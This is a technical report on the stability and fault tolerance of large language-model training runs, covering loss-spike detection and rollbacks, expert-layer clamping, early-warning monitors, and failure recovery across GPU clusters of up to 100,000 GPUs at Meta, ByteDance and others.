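The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the fluctuations follow a bell curve. Medians work well here because a few very large values barely change them, whereas a single spike can inflate an ordinary standard deviation enough to hide the next spike. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

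In one example from the flagship, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, a score of about 15. That score implies ordinary fluctuations of about 0.012, and any loss above roughly 0.95 would have counted as a spike.

The program that acted on spikes during the run used a cruder test. Every 30 minutes it checked the last 35 minutes of losses for ten consecutive steps that were all above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. The jump to 1.07 would not have met this test, and training continued unharmed. These thresholds suit the first of the flagship's two pre-training phases, which ended with a loss near 0.88. The team changed the data for the second phase, and the loss still averaged 0.98 over that phase's last 1,000 steps. Normal training could then meet the first condition, so only the second could distinguish it from a spike.

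The team's standard response was to restart from the latest checkpoint. In 40 cases it rolled back to an earlier one, and 35 of those rollbacks followed a spike. One spike began at step 84,114, when the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4. The loss stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still too high more than 400 steps after the spike began. The team resumed from step 82,001, and the second attempt passed the same point without trouble. Most spikes were much shorter. In the first phase, half of the spikes on the path that led to the final model lasted four steps or fewer.

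That path contains 83 spikes from the first phase and 71 from the second. The team found another 184 and 38 on branches it later abandoned. Rollbacks may have removed fewer than 222 separate problems, because a retry that fails at the same place adds another spike to the count.

### A checkpoint that kept failing

Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and soon spiked again. Of ten such attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. The engineers then rolled back to step 196,000. The run got past the steps where the loss had been spiking, as did four later restarts from step 199,500.

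Spikes soon returned near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and again near 200,520. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, but it got past the last spike only after a rollback to step 200,000.

Restarting a run can help diagnose a loss spike. If the restart passes the step where the loss spiked, the cause was probably temporary, such as a rounding error or a hardware fault. If repeated attempts from one checkpoint fail at the same step, the likely causes are the upcoming data and the state saved in the checkpoint. Starting from an earlier checkpoint can help separate the two, because if the run then passes the same data, the saved state was at least part of the problem. By that reasoning, something was already wrong with the checkpoint at step 199,500 before the loss showed anything unusual, assuming that the later attempts used the same batches in the same order.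 *K2-Horizon* does not identify what was wrong.

The program had no limit on how often it could resume from one checkpoint, because the K2 Team wanted an engineer to choose how far to roll back. A program could probably have made that choice in this case. Going back 3,500 steps was enough the first time and 500 the second, so a rule that doubled the distance after every few failures would likely have got the run past both points. Deciding when to stop rolling back and look for a deeper cause would be harder to reduce to a rule.

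The team could also have lowered the learning rate, but held it at its peak. Some evidence suggests that a lower rate would have helped. In the 0.9-billion-parameter model, the only one whose learning rate fell during pre-training, 91 per cent of the spikes came in the first 40 per cent of the run, compared with 43 to 67 per cent in the runs with a constant rate. The flagship's later training on long documents, at a falling and then low learning rate, had 12 spikes in 57,000 steps, ten of which barely crossed the threshold. That is 21 spikes per 100,000 steps, down from 30 in the second phase of pre-training. However, this stage also needed three rollbacks, slightly more per step than the second phase, and it used different data.

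### Was the flagship unstable because it was large?

The flagship needed 13.8 rollbacks per 100,000 steps in its first phase and 4.6 in its second, compared with 3.9 for the 7-billion-parameter model and at most 1.2 for the other four. At first sight, this suggests that larger runs are harder to manage. The rates per trillion tokens below divide the same rollbacks by the amount of training data. The last column gives the largest value that a single number can take after the model normalizes its internal values, ignoring any learned rescaling.

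| Model | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Rollbacks per trillion tokens | Batch (million tokens) | Peak learning rate | Limit after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8.4 | 0.0008 | 39 |
| 3.7B | 0.1 | 0.05 | 19.9 | 0.0004 | 36 |
| 7B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 19.9 | 0.0003 | 32 |
| 32B | 1.2 | 0.6 | 19.9 | 0.00015 | 36 |
| 36B-A4B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 19.9 | 0.0004 | 36 |
| 375B-A23B, phase 1 | 13.8 | 4.1 | 33.6 | 0.00014 | 78 |
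| 375B-A23B, phase 2 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 33.6 | 0.00014 | 78 |

The flagship processed more tokens in each step, so counting rollbacks per step makes it look worse than counting them per token. Per trillion tokens, the 7B model needed more rollbacks than the flagship did in its second phase.

The comparison between the 7B and 32B models is the most informative, because they processed exactly the same batches in the same order. The 32B was stable, although it used twice as much computation as the flagship, while the 7B needed 43 rollbacks, one of which went back 22,124 steps, about 2 per cent of the whole run. So neither the text nor the model's size can explain the difference by itself. The 7B had twice the learning rate of the 32B, but the 3.7B had an even higher rate and needed only one rollback. A mixture-of-experts architecture does not explain instability by itself either, since the 36B-A4B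 was among the most stable of the six models.

The flagship also lacked a safeguard that four of the smaller models had. A common normalization step called RMSNorm rescales a list of d numbers so that their typical size is 1, but a single number can still be as large as √d if all the others are close to zero. For the flagship, d is 6,144 and the limit is 78. In the 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B models, the team split the list into two or four groups and normalized each separately, which lowers the limit to between 32 and 36. *K2-Horizon* reports that this change substantially improved stability. Its absence may therefore have contributed to the flagship's spikes, and another team could add it. However, the 7B model had the lowest limit of all and still had problems during training.

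Each model had only one run, so luck could also explain some of the pattern, as it did in the small-scale experiments with noisy data. The K2-Horizon record shows that a large run can need a lot of repair, but it is weak evidence that size was the reason.

### Changing the model instead of the checkpoint

DeepSeek found that rolling back V4's training run stopped the spikes only temporarily. The spikes came with outliers, extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers that routing seemed to make worse. *DeepSeek-V4* calls this a vicious cycle but doesn't explain every step. One plausible explanation is that an update changes the model's internal values and the router's choices at the same time, so an expert that already produces extreme values can suddenly receive tokens that make them more extreme.

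One of the company's two remedies, Anticipatory Routing, breaks the link between those changes. At each step the model computes with its current weights but sends tokens to experts it chose with older weights. To do this, the training program fetches each batch several steps early, runs it through the current model, and stores the chosen experts for later. A sudden change in the weights therefore cannot immediately redirect tokens.

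The extra pass through the model makes each step take about 20 per cent longer, so DeepSeek turns the method on only when needed. A program detects a spike, rolls the run back a short way, trains with the older routing choices for a while, then returns to normal. If the method were active for a twentieth of a run, it would add about 1 per cent to the training time.

The other remedy, SwiGLU clamping, limits the outliers directly. SwiGLU is the calculation inside each expert. It produces two lists of numbers from the same input, passes one, the gate, through a smooth function, and multiplies the lists entry by entry. Two matching entries of 100 would give a product of about 10,000. DeepSeek limited the other list to values between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10, so no product can be much larger than 100. It used this clamp throughout training for both V4 models and credits OpenAI with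 the technique.

DeepSeek reports that both remedies stabilized training without making the models worse, but it doesn't give spike counts with and without them. It also lacks a full theory of why they work. Another team could easily copy the remedies, but without such a theory, that team could not know in advance whether they would suit a different router or a much deeper model.

The Chinese company StepFun had a more stable run with a similar design. *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token. StepFun trained it with Muon on more than 17 trillion tokens, using 4,096 GPUs, and reports a single loss spike. By the 6ND estimate, the run took a little over 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total.

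StepFun attributes the smooth run to detailed measurement. Its GPUs produced nearly 6 million messages per training step, reporting measurements such as gradient norms and the load on each expert. Collecting them the ordinary way would have roughly doubled the length of each step. Instead, the engineers had every GPU send its measurements to a separate server and carry on training, which cut the delay to about a tenth of a second per step.

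The measurements helped the engineers find three problems. One appeared in early experiments, where the loss sometimes shot up and never recovered. Resuming from a nearby checkpoint often avoided the failure, which suggested a chance numerical error. Simulations showed that part of Muon's calculation could, in rare cases, produce huge errors in BF16. They moved only that part to FP16, which keeps more digits, and the spikes stopped.

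They also found "dead" experts, whose outputs had shrunk almost to nothing. The router was still sending these experts a normal share of tokens, so a team that monitored only the router would have missed them.

The third problem resembled DeepSeek's. In the deepest layers, the outputs of one or two experts grew explosively while the rest stayed normal, and the training loss showed almost no sign of it. StepFun compared runs with no intervention, with a limit on the experts' weights, and with a limit on the values inside the experts. The limit on weights only delayed the growth, but the limit on values stopped it. All three loss curves looked the same throughout the comparison, so the test doesn't show that the growth would eventually have caused a loss spike.

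StepFun's engineers did most of their diagnosis through trials and measurements before and alongside the main run, so they had little to repair in the run itself. That is encouraging for a future team with a limited budget. But Step 3.5 Flash is much smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 45 layers compared with 61, and no experiment separates the effect of better measurement from those of size, design and luck.

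### Warnings before the loss moves

An alarm well before a spike would prevent a lot of lost work and guesswork. The gradient norm is an obvious candidate because every training program already computes it. The K2 Team tested whether a high gradient norm made a spike more likely to begin, allowing for how recently the run had spiked or restarted. They found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, when each one-standard-deviation increase in the log of the norm multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. Higher norms 11 to 100 steps beforehand made no measurable difference.

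Even the short-range signal is of limited use. On the path to the final model, a spike began about once every 2,500 steps in the first phase. An increase of one standard deviation multiplies those odds by 1.9, to about one in 1,300. An increase of three standard deviations raises them only to about one in 370 at any given step, so a program that rolled back on that evidence would nearly always be wrong. The K2 Team adds that the rise may be the beginning of the spike itself.

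Monitors built for particular faults can warn of trouble much earlier. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* tests one on a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. The researchers deliberately damaged the model's attention calculation by cutting digits from certain numbers in the backward pass. In theory, the resulting errors push the weights in the same few directions, so they build up while ordinary noise cancels out. The monitor therefore takes the change in the attention weights over the last 500 steps and measures how many directions it spreads across.

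With the most severe damage, the loss began to rise near step 19,000. By step 15,000, one measure of this spread in the weights' recent change had already dropped to 51 per cent of its value in a healthy run, while the loss was still falling and test scores were still improving. The same measure applied to the weights themselves stood at 96 per cent and would have looked normal. A separate monitor for the router barely moved, which would have pointed an engineer towards the attention mechanism.

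Four thousand steps is a generous warning, but the researchers knew which fault to look for because they had introduced it. They also had a healthy run for comparison, which matters because the spread can be low in a healthy model too. A team training its largest model yet has no such run. It could use a smaller model as a rough guide, or look for a sudden change in the run's own trend. With the mildest damage, the monitor also showed a deviation, but the researchers report no rise in the loss. An engineer who saw that reading would not know whether it was a false alarm or a very early warning.

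It is also difficult to build a monitor for the spikes in the largest runs, because nobody has identified the mechanism behind them. Farid lists as an open problem whether they come from crossing a stability limit, from a brief overshoot into a flatter region, or from leaving one valley of the loss for another.

### Language models as run monitors

Scher and colleagues' draft would let people keep running existing AI models, so a model that could read training logs as well as an experienced engineer might preserve the skill through a long halt. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used 682 real training runs to test how well language models predict a run's course. They gave each model the first fifth of a run, along with its settings, a description and some of its code, and asked it to forecast the rest. On smooth loss curves, the best language models did about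 as well as the best statistical curve-fitting method, or slightly better.

Predicting failure was much harder. In a separate test with 100 failed runs and 200 similar healthy ones, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol read logs that ended 2 per cent of the planned run before the failure. Given one failing and one healthy run, they rated the failing one as riskier 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the logs ended 10 per cent of the planned run before the failure, language models scored only 61 to 67 per cent.

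Zhao and colleagues also tested monitors on runs in progress, allowing each monitor false alarms on one in five healthy runs. Language models given all the available information caught 36 per cent of the failures, while a conventional statistical method that used only features of the curve caught 41 per cent. One simple threshold did better, but it relied on the same quantity that the researchers had used to label 38 of the failures.

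These results are better evidence about the logs than about the models' understanding of training. In another experiment, the researchers trained 72 small models and made a code change that took effect only after the part of the run they showed. Given a description of the change, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both correctly predicted which run would finish with the lower loss in all 36 pairs, so they could work out the effect of a cause they were told about. Diagnosing a failure that has left no trace in the loss is a different problem, and StepFun's exploding experts were such a failure. A language model might do much better with StepFun's measurements of individual experts, but Zhao and colleagues did not test that, nor did they test the stronger successors to both models.

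Repairing a run takes more than predicting its failure. *Interactive Training* (2025) introduces software that lets a person or an AI agent change a run's settings while it trains, but cautions that agents may have seen too few examples of such interventions to intervene reliably. Companies rarely publish the logs that would contain these examples, but people and AI systems can study the training logs that the K2 Team has released for all six of its models.

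### Practising on saved failures

Under a compute cap, engineers could still get some practice at rescuing large runs by restarting from a saved checkpoint that reliably fails, much as pilots rehearse emergencies in flight simulators. The failure at step 199,500 of the K2-Horizon flagship came about 40 steps after the checkpoint. Repeating those steps takes around 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6ND estimate. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model, enough for about 500 attempts.

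The exercise would still need a fairly large machine. The flagship's weights and Adam's two averages take up about 4.5 terabytes in 32-bit numbers, which is more than 56 H100s can hold, so the exercise would have to take place in one of the draft's monitored facilities. Different hardware or software might round numbers differently and make the spike disappear. Trainees who already knew that a rollback to step 196,000 had worked would learn less than the engineers who had to find that out.

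Most of the material needed for such a simulator is not kept. The K2 Team deletes older checkpoints to save space and usually keeps one for every 5,000 steps, so the checkpoint at step 199,500 is probably gone. A company that wanted to preserve the skill could save its worst checkpoints, along with the optimizer state and the batches that followed, and this would cost little compared with the run.

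## Keeping tens of thousands of accelerators working through failures

Many of the faults that stop a large run come from the machines rather than the model, such as a failed memory chip, a broken network cable or a frozen operating system. Because training is synchronous, the whole cluster sits idle until a person or a program has found the bad machine, replaced it and restarted the job. An engineer with one server rarely sees such a fault, but Meta's engineers saw one about every three hours on 16,384 GPUs. In 2024 their software already handled nearly all of them.

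### Why failures multiply

If accelerators fail at random and independently, each once every m hours on average, a cluster of N accelerators has a failure every m/N hours on average. Engineers call this the cluster's mean time to failure. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates from Meta's training records that m is about 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, for an Nvidia H100. At that rate, a server with eight GPUs averages more than eight months between failures. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs averages three hours, one of 100,000 half an hour, and one of a million three minutes.

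The rate fits what smaller teams have seen. At that rate, a run on 480 GPUs would have a failure about every four days, and *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs, reports hardware problems almost every week. The team kept four spare servers in addition to the 60 in use. Each time a server failed, they replaced it with a spare and relaunched the job.

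Each stop also wastes more GPU time on a bigger cluster. A ten-minute stop wastes 80 GPU-minutes on one eight-GPU server and a million on 100,000 GPUs.

### How often to save

A team that saves checkpoints too often spends its time saving, and one that saves too rarely has to repeat a lot of work after each failure. Let c be the time a checkpoint takes, t the time between checkpoints and M the mean time to failure. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so the share of time lost is roughly

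L = c/t + t/(2M)

The loss is smallest where its slope is zero, that is, where −c/t² + 1/(2M) = 0. This gives

t = √(2cM)

With a 30-second checkpoint and a failure every 18 minutes (1,080 seconds), the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 30 × 1,080) ≈ 255 seconds, a little over four minutes. The run then loses about 12 per cent of its time to saving checkpoints and another 12 per cent to repeating work lost in failures. These two losses are always equal at the best interval and add up to √(2c/M), where c is the checkpoint time and M is the average time between failures, so cutting the checkpoint time to a quarter halves the total. For the largest Llama 3 model, Epoch AI estimates that a checkpoint took about 2.5 seconds, which gives an interval of around four minutes and a loss of 2.1 per cent.

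The formula leaves out the time needed to restart. If every restart takes R, the run loses a further R/M, which no checkpoint schedule can reduce because it doesn't depend on t. With a ten-minute restart, this extra loss is under 6 per cent when the mean time to failure is three hours and 56 per cent when it is 18 minutes.

### The record up to 32,000 GPUs

Meta's OPT-175B run, on 992 GPUs, was interrupted over 40 times in two weeks, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). That is about one interruption every 8,300 GPU-hours, about six times the rate Epoch AI derived for Llama 3. People at other companies also did much of the recovery by hand. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) notes that training frameworks lacked automatic recovery, so developers usually restarted interrupted jobs themselves.

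*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Meta had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance. The other 419 were unexpected, and hardware caused about 78 per cent of those. Effective training time, the share of wall-clock time that produces progress the team keeps, still stayed above 90 per cent. Because recovery was largely automated, engineers had to intervene substantially only three times.

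*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a later recurring job that Meta ran on about 32,000 GPUs. The job averaged 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3, and its effective training time was 95 to 97 per cent. The table compares these runs with Meta's figures for 100,000 GPUs. The GPU-hours are conversions that assume eight GPUs per server.

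| Run | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | 8 hours | 8,300 | Not given |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 | Over 90% |
| Meta's recurring job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta at 100,000 GPUs, synchronous | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 | 44% (calculated) |

Between Llama 3 and the recurring job, the cluster doubled in size and effective training time went up, so better hardware and software more than made up for the extra chips. But the main causes of interruptions changed, and an engineer moving from one cluster to the next would have had to relearn which parts to suspect. Errors in the GPUs' arithmetic units had been the leading cause, but fell to 7.4 per cent of interruptions after Meta worked on them. GPU memory became the leading cause, at 22.9 per cent. Faults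 in devices on PCIe, the connection between a server's processor and its other parts, rose from a negligible share to 18 per cent, partly because a firmware bug stopped storage drives from writing data.

Automation handled most of these interruptions well. The exceptions included 37 caused by numerical errors and silent data corruption (wrong results that trigger no error message), which took people hours or days to trace.

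### An unexplained jump in the failure rate

Salpekar and colleagues put Meta's figure for a 100,000-GPU cluster at one interruption every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. That is more than the rate from the 32,000-GPU job implies. A 100,000-GPU cluster has 12,500 servers, so 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day comes to about 29 a day, or one every 50 minutes. Even Llama 3's higher rate would give only one every 30 minutes.

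The paper offers no explanation. It calls the figure an estimate in its introduction and production data later. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites an older projection of a failure every 0.23 hours on 131,072 GPUs, which scales to almost exactly 18 minutes on 100,000. Meta's number may therefore be a projection too, though the match could be a coincidence. If it comes from counting failures on the new cluster, the cluster's age could be part of the reason, since Epoch AI notes that new hardware usually fails more often during a break-in period.

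### What goes wrong at 100,000 GPUs

On 32,000 GPUs, recovering from checkpoints took only 3 to 5 per cent of Meta's GPU time. On 100,000 GPUs, failures were more frequent and each recovery took longer, up to ten minutes. If recovery takes ten of every 18 minutes, only eight minutes, or 44 per cent of the time, remain for training. The real figure would be lower, because a run must also repeat some work after each failure.

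Salpekar and colleagues timed the steps of a recovery. Returning every GPU to the company's scheduler and requesting new ones could take five minutes, but keeping a few GPUs on standby removed most of that delay. Starting the training program and loading the checkpoint took about as long on a large cluster as on a smaller one. The first training step took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds because the program had to compile code and fetch its first batches of data.

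The step that grew most was setting up connections. GPUs exchange data through a communication library, usually Nvidia's NCCL, which needs a list of all the participating GPUs before it starts. Connecting them took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, so the time grew twelvefold while the cluster grew sixfold. Meta had already rewritten the library to start faster. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rewrite made start-up as much as 11 times faster on 96,000 GPUs.

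*MegaScale* (2024), from TikTok's owner ByteDance, reports that the standard software took 1,047 seconds to connect 2,048 GPUs. GPUs belong to many overlapping groups, and every process had to wait for all the others each time it finished setting up a group. A bigger cluster has more groups and longer waits, so the total time grew with the square of the cluster's size. On a small cluster, nobody would have noticed the delay. By changing the order of the work, the team cut the time to under 5 seconds on 2,048 GPUs and under 30 seconds on more than 10,000.

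Loading a checkpoint is now often a small part of recovery. In one coordinated restart described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), restoring the saved state took 11.8 per cent of the time between the failure and the next completed step.

### Training on while part of the cluster restarts

To avoid restarting the whole cluster after a failure, Meta used fault-tolerant HSDP (hybrid-sharded data parallelism), which divides the GPUs into replicas. Each replica holds a complete copy of the model and optimizer, split among its GPUs, and processes its own share of the batch. In Meta's test, 98,304 H100s formed 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs, spread across four buildings. GPUs communicate constantly within a replica but exchange only gradients with other replicas. This suits the network because a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack.

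When a GPU fails, the others detect the failure when it misses a 60-second deadline. Some GPUs may already have received their combined gradients while others have not, so the members of each replica vote. If all of them have finished the exchange, the replica updates its weights. If any has not, they all discard the gradients and retry the step. The votes can differ between replicas, and any replica that falls a step behind catches up later in the same way as a repaired one.

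The healthy replicas then have to exchange gradients without the missing one. They do this through all-reduce, an operation that sums the gradients from all participants and returns the total to each. In NCCL, all-reduce runs on the GPUs, which is fast, but GPUs are poorly suited to handling failures, which can require dropping a dead member, opening new connections or distinguishing a temporary fault from a fatal one. Meta wrote a new all-reduce in which CPUs handle those tasks and the GPUs only move and add the data. In tests with 2 to 16 participants, it ran at close to NCCL's speed. Training continues with 11 of the 12 replicas, at about 92 per cent of full speed.

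Meanwhile the failed replica gets a replacement GPU and restarts with out-of-date weights. By the time it has copied newer ones, the others would normally have moved on again. Meta avoids this by having the returning replica contribute a gradient of zero while it catches up. Suppose the healthy replicas are about to train step 100. The returning replica does no training during that step, and instead copies their state from the end of step 99, which takes less time than a step. All-reduce then sums the gradients from every replica. Adding zero doesn't change the sum, which the returning replica receives along with the others. It applies the same update to the same weights, so all 12 replicas begin step 101 with identical models.

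Smaller replicas would lose less capacity with each failure, but every replica has to store the whole model. Meta settled on 10 to 20.

### From 44 to 80 per cent

Salpekar and colleagues calculate that the method raises effective training time to 80 per cent. In each 18-minute cycle the cluster runs at full strength for 8 minutes, stops completely for 3, and runs with 11 of 12 replicas for the other 7:

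(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

The 80 per cent figure rests on a single test on the full cluster and is partly a forecast. When the team killed one replica, the others stopped for about three minutes, and when it rejoined, they lost another 100 seconds. A system that prevents sudden changes in power use caused 45 seconds of the first stop, and a bug caused another 45. The 80 per cent figure uses a total delay of three minutes, which evidently assumes that fixing these two problems saves the full 90 seconds, but the team had not yet been able to get 100,000 GPUs for another test. With the measured delays, the same formula gives about 72 per cent.

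The gain also depends on the unexplained failure rate. With a failure every 50 minutes, ordinary synchronous training with ten-minute restarts would reach 80 per cent, and the new method would reach about 93. That gain is much smaller, though still worthwhile on a cluster this expensive.

Losing a replica makes the batch smaller, which could harm the model. Meta tested this on only 256 GPUs, using mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. In the harshest setting, the team removed three replicas at a time for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. The loss fluctuated after the failures, but by the end it was indistinguishable from that of a run without failures. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the number of surviving replicas smoothed the fluctuations. The team acknowledges that the result may not hold at full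 scale and that almost no company can afford to compare several full-size runs.

### ByteDance's recovery system

ByteDance kept synchronous training and tried to shorten every stage of recovery. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's system, ByteRobust, which reached up to 97 per cent effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

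ByteRobust responds to failures in a fixed order. Small programs check each server's processor, GPUs and network every few seconds, and if one finds a clear fault, the system removes the server at once. If the cause is unclear, it pauses the job and runs diagnostic tests. If the tests find nothing, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job. If the job fails again, it undoes the engineers' latest code changes in case they caused the failure. Its last step is a slow search for a server that is producing wrong results. Across 19 large jobs, removing servers flagged by the regular checks resolved 33 per cent of failures, restarts alone resolved 23 per cent and undoing code changes resolved 9 per cent. About 1 per cent needed the slow search.

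When a job hangs, ByteRobust compares what each process was doing at that moment and removes the whole group of servers containing the processes that differ from the rest. This removes healthy machines too, but it shortens the wait. On the 9,600-GPU cluster, it usually removes eight servers to get rid of one or two bad ones.

Replacements come from a pool of servers that have already passed their checks and loaded the software. ByteDance makes the pool large enough to cover simultaneous failures 99 per cent of the time. A cluster of 128 servers needs two spares and a cluster of 1,024 needs only four, because chance variation is proportionally smaller in a larger group. ByteRobust also copies the model's state to other servers after every training step, with less than 0.9 per cent overhead. It keeps each copy outside the group of servers that might be removed along with the original.

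People cause many of the stops, because the team kept improving its code during the run and had to restart the job to install each new version. ByteRobust can replace the code without rebuilding everything around it, which took 65 seconds instead of 768 in a test on 16,384 GPUs. Changes that aren't urgent wait for the next hardware failure, when the job has to restart anyway.

The 97 per cent is impressive, but ByteDance had easier conditions than Meta. Wan and colleagues list 175 incidents in the three-month job, 20 of which were deliberate changes. If the list is complete, the job failed about once every 14 hours, not counting those changes. ByteDance could therefore have spent 25 minutes recovering from each failure and still reached 97 per cent. At one failure every 18 minutes, Meta would have to recover in about half a minute to do the same.

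### Spares and redundancy in 2026

Later work focuses on the same delays. *AIReSim* (2026) describes a cluster simulator that its developers checked against Meta's failure records. They varied many settings and were surprised to find that only two significantly affected total training time: how long recovery took and how long the job waited to take over a spare server.

Clusters built from large racks need substantial spare capacity. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) analyses a Meta cluster of 1,024 racks with 72 GPUs each. At the failure rates it uses, something breaks about every half hour. Each failure loses around nine minutes, because detecting the fault takes a minute, restarting takes six, and the job repeats about two minutes of work. If one broken tray of two GPUs puts its whole rack out of use for a day,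 roughly 47 racks are under repair at any moment, and Meta would need to hold 8.6 per cent of the cluster's capacity in reserve. Effective training time, which here also counts idle spares as waste, is 66 to 69 per cent for every arrangement considered in the paper.

The best arrangement used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight as spares. The working GPUs could use the spares' share of the electricity to run about 3 per cent faster, and the cluster did about 2 per cent more useful work than with the next best option. The best arrangement depends on the repair time and the failure rate, so an engineer can't simply copy this one to another cluster.

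Sometimes a process crashes while its GPU still works, so no spare is needed. For these cases, Kim and colleagues keep the model's current state in a separate program on the same server and have a second training process ready to take over. Training resumes from the interrupted step without loading a checkpoint. On up to 72 GPUs, this was 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best existing checkpoint methods. Their claim of more than 95 per cent productive time on 131,072 GPUs comes from a simulation.

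Another approach is to do some of the work more than once. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) give each group of GPUs a list of several shares of the batch, with every share on several groups' lists. Normally each group computes only the first share on its list. When a group fails, the survivors also compute their second shares, which include the missing one, and a planner reorders the lists to limit the extra work. Unlike Meta's method, this recovers the full gradient at every step, but it takes two to three times the computation. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, it finished training 40 to 50 per cent sooner than simple duplication. It makes sense only if restarts take up most of the day. Lee and colleagues assume that on such a cluster a restart could last over an hour while failures arrive every five minutes.

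*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a method that abandons synchronous training. Several copies of the model train independently, and a central program periodically merges their progress without waiting for slow or broken copies. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing once a year, a single synchronized copy that could drop failed chips and continue did useful work 40 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for 16 independent copies. Models trained this way scored about as well as conventionally trained ones, but the team used only thousands of real chips.

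### Do failures limit the size of a run?

Epoch AI argues that hardware failures do not prevent training on much larger clusters. It estimates the limit as the cluster size at which saving a checkpoint takes as long as the average time between failures. For the largest Llama 3 model, which would take 2.5 seconds to save to storage, the limit is about 70 million GPUs. If each GPU instead copies its state into the memory of other GPUs, saving takes 0.32 seconds and the limit rises to 560 million. Larger models would take longer to save, but they would be trained on bigger clusters with more network capacity, and the limit rises into the billions.

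The argument holds for checkpoints, but they are no longer the main source of lost time. Epoch AI mentions recovery time but leaves it out of the formula. Applying the same test to Meta's ten-minute restart, at Epoch AI's failure rate, lowers the limit from 70 million GPUs to 300,000. With a three-minute stop, the limit is a million. Both limits are overestimates, because connection times grow with the cluster.

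Epoch AI's broader conclusion could still be right. Meta, ByteDance and Google DeepMind each found a way to lose much less time, and none of their methods has an obvious limit near today's cluster sizes. But engineers had to design those methods, because a team that ran the synchronous software from a 32,000-GPU cluster on 100,000 GPUs would, by Meta's figures, waste more than half of the larger cluster's time.

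### How much of the skill is now in software

Most of the work of handling routine failures is automated. Engineers stepped in for fewer than 1 per cent of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions, and ByteRobust's sequence of responses is close to what an experienced operator would do by hand. Some of the code is public, including Meta's communication library. *K2-Horizon* describes a system in which a single command relaunches a run from its latest valid checkpoint.

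Engineers can also practise much of this without a large cluster. *FailBench* (2026) introduces a test system that injects crashes into seven kinds of distributed training and compares eight ways of handling them. Meta built an emulator that runs the control software for 100,000 GPUs on ordinary processors, skipping the arithmetic. It showed that the program for agreeing which replicas were healthy would take nine seconds at that scale. The engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the GPUs arrived, and the real cluster then matched the prediction. The emulator could not reproduce the power system's 45-second delay, which occurred only when 98,000 real GPUs stopped at once.

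A team that had inherited only the software would have the most trouble with new hardware and new code. Wan and colleagues found that diagnostic tools lag behind each new generation of GPUs, and in one case a diagnostic tool slowed the GPUs down. Effective training time also fell late in their run, partly because a newly deployed feature for long documents kept failing.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow operators to keep running existing models for customers, which would preserve some of these skills, such as replacing faulty GPUs and managing spares. But the Beam team could repair a failure in the servers running its model without stopping anything else, so this work gives little practice in restarting a whole cluster at once.

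Restart drills would give that practice with little computation. At the speed Meta measured, its 98,304 GPUs perform about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so they could run for more than six hours before reaching the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the draft bans a training run. At Meta's reported rate, about 20 failures would occur in that time. But any drill longer than four minutes would need the inspectors' approval, and they might well refuse, since a team that stayed in practice could break out of the agreement sooner.

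## Finding hardware and software errors that raise no alarm

When a chip stops working, the run halts and software can usually find the faulty chip. Silent data corruption is much harder to trace because the chip keeps running and no error message identifies it. A bug in the training software can do the same kind of damage. A machine that stalls without reporting an error can be almost as hard to locate, because thousands of others are stalled waiting for it.

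### How a wrong number gets in and spreads

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) traces most silent corruption in large runs to hidden hardware defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after long stress. Server memory normally stores extra bits that reveal when data has changed, but arithmetic circuits often have no such check. If a circuit multiplies two numbers wrongly, the program stores the wrong result and keeps running.

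The damage depends on which bit is wrong. BF16 has one bit for the sign, eight for the scale of the number and seven for its digits. If a fault flips the last digit bit of 0.5, the result is about 0.504, which is no worse than ordinary rounding. If it flips the highest scale bit, the result is about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

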